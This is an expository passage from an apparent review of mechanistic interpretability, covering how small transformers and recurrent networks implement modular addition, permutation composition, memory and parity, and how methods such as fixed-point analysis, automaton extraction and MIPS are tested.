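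With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of the Pizza network. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. Accuracy with three circles was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

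On the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. If only the Clock formula had been tested, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the wrong explanation.

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention set somewhere between constant and fully adjustable to see when each procedure appeared. The Pizza dominated when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp switch between them. These results cover only networks whose input points formed clean circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task and 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain most of these.

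### How the units produce the scores

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contained the right sines and cosines, but not how its ReLU units produced them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) says their account left the MLP a black box. It treats the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which each of many units contributes a sample and the sum approximates a smooth curve.

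The mathematics is easiest to follow in a network with no attention, in which each unit simply adds its responses to the two inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained such networks, with 512 units, on addition modulo 23. They found that each unit settled on one frequency and a phase $\phi$, which shifts its wave sideways. A unit's input is

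$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right).$$

Its effect on the score of answer $c$ follows another wave, $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$, with exactly twice the phase. For their proofs, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring. Squaring the input and multiplying by the output wave gives one term without $\phi$ and others that contain it. The phases of the units spread evenly around the circle, so the terms containing $\phi$ cancel when the network adds up its units. The average is

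$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Pizza algorithm's score with a square in place of the absolute value. No single unit adds the numbers reliably, but the units' errors cancel out, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote.

The formula also predicts mistakes. It equals

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)),$$

so when the network sums over all its frequencies, the answers 2a and 2b also get raised scores, about half as high as that of the right answer. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the strongest wrong answers should be 10 and 18.

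He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, every unit contains a random mixture of all the frequencies. They prove that the frequencies then compete within each unit, and that the one with the greatest initial strength and best-matched initial phases comes to dominate. In this simplified setting, the starting weights can therefore be used to predict which frequency each unit will learn, which was not possible with the progress measures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports similar patterns when a network adds pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5.

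However, the result does not hold for every network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with one unit need not settle on a single frequency.

Layers may also become organised at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that the output weights form a circle first, because every training example adjusts them, and that the corrections passed back through them then pull the input points into the same plane. A researcher who looked only at the input points would think the change began later than it did.

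### Remainders and approximate remainders

By 2025 there were several explanations of how networks perform modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the algorithms these explanations describe are all versions of a single, more general procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

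The theorem lets us split a sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Modulo 3, the numbers become 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Modulo 4, they become 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so the answer is the one number that lies in both cosets.

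A prime such as 113 cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a unit responds to similarly. With a modulus of 66, a unit of frequency 11 completes a full wave every six numbers, so it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, numbers six apart land about 5° apart on the circle, and the unit responds to them almost identically. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and combining several identifies the correct one.

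They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in their experiments the number used grew roughly logarithmically too. For a modulus of 113, their formula shows that four frequencies chosen at random give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer will outscore every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

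They then examined MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every unit received a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no multiplication. When they replaced all the units in their MLPs with such waves, accuracy stayed at 100%. Waves in $a+b$ appeared in the later layers of transformers.

The link to the Chinese remainder theorem is looser than the name suggests. When the modulus was 66, networks favoured frequencies that match exact cosets, which supports the link. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that matched no exact coset, whereas the theorem needs several exact remainders. The proposal's generality also comes from leaving out detail. The Clock and the Pizza both fit it, so it does not distinguish between them. Whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on which intermediate quantities count as steps.

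### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, questioned whether the Clock exists in trained networks at all. They downloaded two models published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. They grouped the MLP units by frequency and recorded each group's inputs to the ReLU for all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

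If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would share a point, and the points would form a circle. If it had only added the coordinates, the points would fill a disc. In both models, the points filled a disc. The two-dimensional PCA plot captured more than 99% of the variation.

They also proved why this should happen, assuming that every first-layer unit receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. The points fill a disc if the two waves always have the same phase, and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the phases are independent. Neither case produces the Clock's circle. Among 703 trained networks, transformers with and without adjustable attention mostly gave discs, as did MLPs that add the two inputs first. MLPs that receive the inputs side by side gave a torus. Later layers turned both shapes into something close to a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues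 conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence. They used a single modulus, 59, and trained on 90% of the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30%. Some first-layer units in the transformers with adjustable attention contained a wave in $a+b$, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication. The two kinds of transformer also differed clearly on one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate them. This measure compares how sensitive the scores are to each input, though it did not classify every network correctly.

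### What remains of the 2023 account

Later studies support Nanda and colleagues' claims about frequencies. They repeatedly find that such networks put numbers on circles, use a limited set of frequencies, and give the highest score to the answer for which $a+b-c$ is a whole number of turns. The three stages of training also do not depend on the Clock, because restricted and excluded loss involve only the waves in the final scores, regardless of how the network produces them.

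The claim that attention multiplies the coordinates has held up less well. The 2023 ablations could not have settled it, because keeping only the waves in $a+b$ would have improved a Pizza network too. This ablation removes the Pizza's dependence on $a-b$ and turns its scores into the Clock's.

The fit to the scores is more informative. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula could account for at most 81% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues measured 95%, so their network's scores were closer to the Clock's, even if its first layer had the same disc as a Pizza. The two findings are compatible because the disc describes the MLP's input, while the scores are the network's final output.

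More recent work distinguishes the procedure from the units that carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced the Pizza algorithm. This fits the geometric findings, because their networks received the two inputs side by side, the design that gives a torus and little dependence on $a-b$.

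The number of units involved varied widely, however, so the size of a circuit is a poor guide to its algorithm. With a standard learning rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every unit a training signal of equal size, the computation spread over about 254. They could also make this change after grokking, without reducing accuracy on unseen pairs.

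The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast as the spread-out ones, largely by using their idle units. This is a problem for Morrison's proposal that learning speed on altered tasks determines which algorithm a network implements, because the two kinds of network learned at different speeds while performing the same computation.

### Permutations as matrices or as cosets

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in succession always gives one of the 120. A set with an operation of this kind is called a group. Modular addition also gives a group, but the order of the inputs matters only for permutations.

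Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation account to all finite groups. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses each possible answer. Only the right answer produces the matrix that changes nothing, which gets the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues found the expected matrix entries in the weights, but the representations each network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied from run to run.

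Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same networks and reached a different conclusion. Most units took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup. The simplest case relies on every permutation being even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. One unit responds only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, in which case their combination must be odd.

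Other units test where a particular object ends up. In one such unit, the left and right permutations each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and these cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. A ReLU unit also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. If both output zero, the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. Twenty-five facts of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

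Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with ablations, and Stander and colleagues later supported theirs with interventions. Both groups had found real patterns in the weights, so neither could settle the disagreement by citing its own pattern again.

### Judging explanations by the proofs they allow

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proposed a stricter test. Researchers who understand a network should be able to use that understanding to prove the network's accuracy with less work than trying every input. They could then judge an explanation by how much accuracy it guarantees and how long the proof takes.

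They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the least by which the idealised network's right answer beats every wrong one.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts a pair as proved if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

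The real network's accuracy is at least the share of proved pairs. This holds even if the explanation is false, because the program always checks the idealised network against the real weights.

Wu and colleagues also tested their own explanation. They found that the matrices in these networks shuffle a fixed set of vectors among themselves. For five objects, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each unit corresponds to a pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 units.

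This explains both earlier observations. The units contain matrix entries because the matrices move the vectors, and they are constant on cosets because all the permutations in a coset move a given vector to the same place. It also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 units.

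Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Testing all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that every network was perfectly accurate. Proofs based on the vector sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues also could not obtain a useful guarantee from the account by Chughtai and colleagues, which did not explain how the ReLU units multiply matrices.

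Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many departed from the vector-set explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the pairs of vectors. All of these networks answered every question correctly, so testing their outputs would not have revealed the difference.

Interventions had been less useful for distinguishing correct explanations from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which Wu's group knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Such experiments can be strong evidence against an explanation when they fail, but their success here did not show that the coset explanation was right.

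Proofs can instead be too strict. A guarantee of 0% may only reflect an overly cautious proof, since someone has to turn an informal explanation into a program and assume the worst wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified. The coset explanation does describe real structure in all 100 networks, despite its score. A good guarantee also does not show that an explanation is the only one possible, because a different one might support an equally short proof. The reduction in computation was modest, about a factor of three, on networks small enough to check completely.

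## Recurrent networks: turning hidden states into a program

The networks in the previous section take in all their input at once and pass it through a few layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network instead applies one update rule again and again:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the network reads at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state afterwards. Since the network retains nothing else of its earlier input, researchers who can list the hidden states that occur, and work out how each input moves the network from one to another, have a procedure with intermediate steps. (Some recent language models repeat a block of layers in a similar way.)

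A hidden state may consist of hundreds of numbers and can take endlessly many values, so researchers have to reduce it to something much simpler. They either find a few key states that shape how the hidden state changes over time or group the hidden states into a small number of categories.

### Finding the states that stay put

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed starting with fixed points, the hidden states that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input is constant. Near a fixed point, the rule acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, which is far easier to analyse.

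For example, a single unit can store one bit if its rule is $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the unit stays at 0, 0.96 or −0.96 if it starts there. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.96. The two outer values are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them, and they represent the two values of the bit. Zero is unstable and marks the border between them. If the unit is at −0.96, an input pulse of 3 takes it to about 0.8, and it then settles at 0.96. A pulse of 2 takes it just above zero, so it also settles at 0.96. A pulse of 1.9 leaves it just below zero, and it stays near there for a few steps before returning to −0.96.

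In a large network, researchers have to search for such points numerically. For an update rule like the one above, the method minimises

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,|F(h) - h|^2,$$

which is half the squared distance between a state and its successor. It is zero only at a fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, so they used the speed of the hidden state instead of the size of a step.) The search starts many times, from states that the network visits while doing its task. Simply running the network would find the attractors but miss the unstable points, because the network moves away from those.

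The next step is to calculate the Jacobian at each fixed point $h^*$. This is a table $J$ of how much each unit's next value changes when each unit's current value changes slightly, so that

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*).$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which small displacements in certain directions grow or shrink at each step. In the one-unit memory, $J$ is 2 at zero, so a small displacement doubles. At the two attractors $J$ is about 0.17, so a small displacement soon shrinks to almost nothing. In a larger network, a fixed point can be stable in most directions and unstable in a few, which makes it a saddle. If the eigenvalues are complex, displacements rotate around the point.

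### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the three-bit flip-flop task. The network has three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally give a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on the matching input, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore has to store one of eight combinations of signs.

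A search from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one memory state for each combination. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the network moved from either side of such a saddle to one of the attractors. The last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

One experiment tested whether the network uses the saddles to switch memories by varying the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and ended at the new memory. The one-unit memory behaves the same way with pulses of 1.9 and 2.

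The most obvious algorithm for this task is to keep three separate one-bit memories. Three copies of the one-unit memory would have 3³ = 27 fixed points, because each unit could be at any of its three resting values. These points would form a cube, with eight attractors at the corners, 12 saddles on the edges, six points with two unstable directions on the faces and one with three in the centre. No point could have four unstable directions. Sussillo and Barak's network has the right eight memories, but it can't be just three separate ones. An observer could not detect the difference from its outputs if the pulses were of normal size.

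Fixed points can also explain behaviour far from them. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state travels around. The hidden state never came near this point, yet the rotation speed they calculated from the Jacobian there closely matched the output frequency.

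Some tasks require a memory for continuous values. A 100-unit network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be any size, so it had to store two numbers. A perfect solution would have a sheet of fixed points, one for every pair of numbers. The trained network had only two true fixed points, but it also had a sheet of slow points, where the hidden state drifts too little to matter much within a 30-second trial. Researchers choose how slow a point must be to count.

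Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point, and compared the two after a single new pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous value to its new place. This comparison is a better test than a plot of the slow points because the simplified description has to reproduce the network's behavior.

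They deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. The method also requires constant input, so it describes what happens between pulses better than what happens during them.

### Hidden states as the states of a machine

The flip-flop network's eight memories and the pulses that switch between them form a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. Researchers have been extracting such machines from recurrent networks for more than thirty years. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trace the approach to Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in 1989, Giles and colleagues in 1992, and Omlin and Giles in 1996.

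Their own version of the procedure is simple:

1. Run the network on many input sequences and record the hidden state after each one.
2. Treat all sequences that lead to the same hidden state as one state of the automaton.
3. For each state and each possible next symbol, record which state follows.
4. Label each state with the output the network gives there.

If the sequences 011 and 110 lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, it must respond the same way to whatever comes next, because the hidden state is its only record of the earlier input. In a transformer, by contrast, researchers have to establish by experiment which activations carry the relevant information.

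Hidden states are rarely identical, so someone must decide how close two must be to count as the same state, and a small difference between them could grow over a long sequence. An automaton also gives only the sequence of intermediate states, not how the weights compute each transition.

### From a network to Python code

An automaton with hundreds of states is a lookup table, which doesn't explain the network's algorithm. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a fully automatic method that aims to go further by turning a trained recurrent network into a short Python program.

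MIPS first trains networks of different sizes, with five random seeds each, and keeps the smallest that reaches 100% accuracy on test data. It then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, since one can rotate or stretch the space of hidden states and adjust the weights to compensate. MIPS picks a set in which the units interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

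Next, MIPS converts the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5. The update rule is now a table of whole numbers. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. The resulting program goes through the digits from right to left, keeping one bit for the output and one for the carry. At each step it adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than one. This is the binary version of the addition taught in school, known in engineering as a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that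 the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof applies to the network only as far as the network matches the program.

Of the 62 tasks in the test, all of which a recurrent network had learned perfectly, MIPS produced a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 by writing programs from example inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

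| Kind of task | Solved by MIPS | Not solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo *n* | *n* = 3 | *n* = 4 to 8 |
| Odd or even number of ones | in the last 2 bits, the last 3 bits, or all bits so far | in the last 4 bits |
| Recent numbers | recalling a number up to 5 steps back; adding up the last 2 to 7 | |
| Whole list so far | sum | minimum, maximum, most frequent number |

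Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states almost form a neat grid, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong numbers into the table, so no short formula fits, even though a person could often still see the pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stores information in continuous quantities, so there is no finite list of states to extract.

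MIPS's successes depend on choices that the network's activity does not determine. Four clusters can be labelled with two bits in 24 ways, all of which fit the network perfectly, and MIPS picks the one that gives the shortest program. Eight clusters allow 40,320 labellings and sixteen allow about 2 × 10¹³, which may be why MIPS failed on the last four bits, a task that needs sixteen states. Simplifying the weights also leads to a simpler program. Without this step, the program for a network that adds up the last five numbers has five variables that start at values such as 198, −11 and 483, and it updates them with long formulas. With the simplification, the variables just hold the last five numbers.

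Both programs describe the same network equally accurately and differ only in the coordinates they use for its hidden state. The choice between them depends on a preference for short programs. MIPS also analyses the smallest network it can find, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work on recurrent networks that people have trained for other reasons.

### Learning to tell odd from even

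MIPS examines a network after training. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every epoch, which let them watch the machine take shape.

They used the streaming parity task, in which the network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and must output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can do this by switching state when it reads a 1 and keeping its state when it reads a 0.

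The network had a single recurrent layer of 100 units. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it on every sequence of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in all. Training did not reward correct answers on longer sequences, and a network could fit all the examples by memorising them. The trained network was still accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

The extracted automata show how the network reached this solution. At the start of training, its small random weights put most hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and its outputs were arbitrary. As the network learned, the automaton grew into a complete tree that branched in two at each symbol, with a separate state for every training sequence. Such an automaton can store the right answer for each example, but it has no transitions after the tenth symbol.

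Around the time the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, joining branches of the tree until every transition led back to an existing state and the automaton became finite. At that moment, the loss on unseen sequences fell abruptly for all the lengths tested, from 25 to 10,000 symbols. A finite automaton that is correct on all short sequences should also be correct on longer ones, because it keeps returning to the same states.

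This would work only if the right states merged. Merging the state for an "even" sequence with the state for an "odd" one would make the machine give wrong outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe checked all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that ended up merging, and in every pair the correct outputs were the same for both states after any possible continuation. About half of randomly chosen pairs would pass this check.

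The final automaton had far more than two states. A standard procedure for combining equivalent states reduced it to the two-state machine, which confirms that the network had learned parity. But the reduced machine contains little information about the algorithm. Any function that a finite automaton can compute has only one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states, so two networks that solve the task with quite different automata will reduce to the same machine.

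The unreduced automaton is more informative because it rules out another way to solve the task, which is to count the ones and check whether the total is even. A network that counted would need a new hidden state for every new total, so its automaton would never become finite. The states merged, so this network did not count, which a test of its outputs could not have shown.

### Why the states merge

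A network with 100 units has plenty of room to keep its hidden states apart, so it is surprising that so many end up in the same place. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this by continuity. Suppose two sequences should lead to the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. Nearby hidden states give similar outputs, so moving the other sequence's hidden state closer to that of the first improves its output. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two states together.

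To turn this into mathematics, they considered two hidden states that are already close to each other, and treated both the states and the outputs that follow from them as free to change independently. If $d_0$ is the distance between the states at the start and $d$ the distance after training, they found that

$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

$B$ measures how much the correct outputs differ across the continuations in the training data. If they differ for even one continuation, $B$ is above zero and so is $d$, which means that the two states stay apart. If the correct outputs always agree, $B$ is zero, and $d^2$ equals either $A$ or zero, whichever is larger. In that case everything depends on

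$$A = d_0^2 - N\,\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}\cdot\frac{\langle e^2\rangle}{d_0^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations, $\langle e^2\rangle$ is the average squared difference between the network's initial outputs for the two sequences, and $\tau_h$ and $\tau_y$ describe how slowly the hidden states and the outputs learn. The states merge if $A$ is negative, as happens when they start close together and many continuations pull on them.

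Small initial weights bring hidden states closer together at every step. If each step shrinks distances by a factor of about $G$, the condition for merging becomes roughly

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m},$$

together with the requirement that the correct outputs always agree. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, which is zero here. If $G$ is 0.5, each extra symbol in the shorter sequence doubles the right-hand side for a given $N$.

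Van Rossem and Saxe tested predictions that follow from this condition. States that belong to very short sequences should stay separate, and mergers did appear only above a certain length. This accounts for the surplus states in the final automaton. Merging should also require enough training data and small enough initial weights. When they varied both, they found a sharp boundary, which they call a phase transition. Networks on one side fitted the training data with a tree and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols, while networks on the other side got all of those sequences right.

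In this formula, agreeing states approach each other from the start, so it does not explain why the tree appears first. A second version of the model allows the two states to learn at different speeds. When they do, the distance between them grows before it shrinks. In the trained network, pairs with a larger difference in learning speed did move apart more often.

The theory ignores the fact that all the hidden states in a real network depend on the same weights and so cannot move independently, and it covers only pairs that are already close. Some pairs that met the condition never merged, perhaps because they never came near each other. Van Rossem and Saxe obtained similar results with a different activation function and with tasks they generated from random automata. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, however, the attention patterns showed clear merging, but the hidden states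 did not.

Van Rossem and Saxe could have extracted the final automaton from the finished network alone, but they needed earlier checkpoints to see that the general procedure developed from a memorised one. Without those checkpoints, the surplus states would have looked odd.

### The same task in thousands of networks

A finding from one network may not hold for others. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the sine wave, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks covered every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random seeds for each.

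They compared the networks in two ways. The geometric comparison measures how well a linear map can match one network's hidden states to another's. Networks clustered by design and activation function in this comparison. On the signal-adding task, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. Similar activity is therefore poor evidence that two networks work the same way.

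For the other comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared only the fixed points and the routes between them, not the shape of the activity. They started each flip-flop network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it ended up, which gave a graph of possible moves. These graphs were very similar across all the designs. The network they show in detail has eight attractors and saddles with one, two and three unstable directions, the same kinds of fixed point that three separate one-bit memories would have. Sussillo and Barak's network, which they had trained with another learning method, also had eight memories, but two of its saddles had four unstable directions.

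The reported agreement is also somewhat overstated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare graphs of the same size, so they discarded the flip-flop networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the networks most likely to work differently. On the signal-adding task, the graphs still clustered by activation function, and some designs used many directions to do what others did in one.

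Solutions vary more on other tasks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several types of solution for each task it examines. Networks that did equally well in training gave different answers when tested beyond the training range, and those differences matched differences in their internal dynamics. In a two-neuron network, the starting weights determined which solution emerged.

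In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks, identical except for their random seed, to switch between four rhythms. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of units. But the switching mechanism varied, even between runs for the same pair of rhythms. Some switches activated different units, others shifted the average activity of the whole network, and others changed the timing between units so that some frequencies cancelled out.

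### Memories without attractors

Networks may agree because the task leaves them no alternative, or because everyone trains them in much the same way. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, separated these possibilities by changing what training rewards. (They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which set out to measure how much solutions vary, among those in which ordinary changes to the training set-up can be enough to produce qualitatively different solutions.)

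They first trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On the flip-flop task, the ordinary solution was again the cube of attractors, and a linear map could predict any network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. Then they trained a new network with a penalty that increased the better its activity could predict an ordinary network's. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that produces the output, since any network that does the task must share that part.

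The new network still performed the flip-flop task, but none of the eight memories was an attractor. Its hidden state kept oscillating, and the pattern of movement encoded the memory. Another network, trained to differ from both earlier ones, had a fixed point for each memory, but all eight were unstable. The outputs of both new networks were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary networks, so they did not compute exactly the same function. With very noisy input, though, the network with unstable fixed points did better than the ordinary ones.

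A network can therefore perform the task without attractors. The eight attractors appear across different seeds, initial weights and recurrent architectures, but not when the training objective changes. A researcher who had studied thousands of ordinary networks could easily have concluded that attractors were the only way to store three bits.

The penalty was artificial, but more natural pressures have similar effects. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) trained networks to store a value of +1 or −1 and output it after a delay, while penalising both large weights and high activity. When the weight penalty dominated, the networks stored the value in stable fixed points. When the activity penalty became strong enough, the fixed points disappeared, and the hidden state followed a precisely timed path on which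 activity stayed low during the delay and rose just before the output was due.

Those networks were more sensitive to noise. For linear networks, Qian and Pehlevan proved that

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the delay, $E_x$ is the total squared activity over time, and $E_q$ measures how strongly random disturbances affect the output. Halving the activity of a network that is already at this limit doubles its sensitivity to noise. The non-linear networks followed roughly the same pattern.

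Ordinary training already favours small weights, which helps to explain why attractors are so common in these studies. It also means that the standard tools may work best on the networks researchers usually train. In the low-activity linear networks, the directions in which activity varied most were not those that most influenced the output, so a PCA plot would have left out much of the activity that did. A search for fixed points would not have revealed where the oscillating flip-flop network kept its memory, and if a hidden state never repeats, there is no short list of states from which to build an automaton. Even some very small recurrent networks trained in the ordinary way have proved hard to analyse.

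## Tests on networks with known programs and on very small networks

Researchers usually can't check their explanation of a trained network against a known correct one. They can test their methods on systems whose workings they already know, or on networks so small that a complete explanation seems possible.

### A microprocessor examined like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and used the images to build a simulation of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and recorded what every transistor did.

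Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two stored numbers. That unit is built from one-bit adders, each adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. A good method should lead towards this description.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These 385 do simple jobs, such as adding bits, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher might conclude from this result that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

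The other analyses also found patterns:

| Analysis | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
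| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
| Summarising all the activity as six signals (matrix factorisation) | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real parts of the design |

The last result is the most relevant to neural networks because the method found variables that the chip uses. But detecting a clock signal does not explain how the chip adds two numbers, just as a successful probe does not identify a network's algorithm.

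Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and could intervene on anything, so more data would not have helped much. They put part of the blame on the games, which use many of the chip's functions at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors might have revealed more. They also say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it. Interpretability researchers can often choose inputs that isolate one task, but they still have to come up with the candidate algorithm.

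### Transformers with a program planted inside

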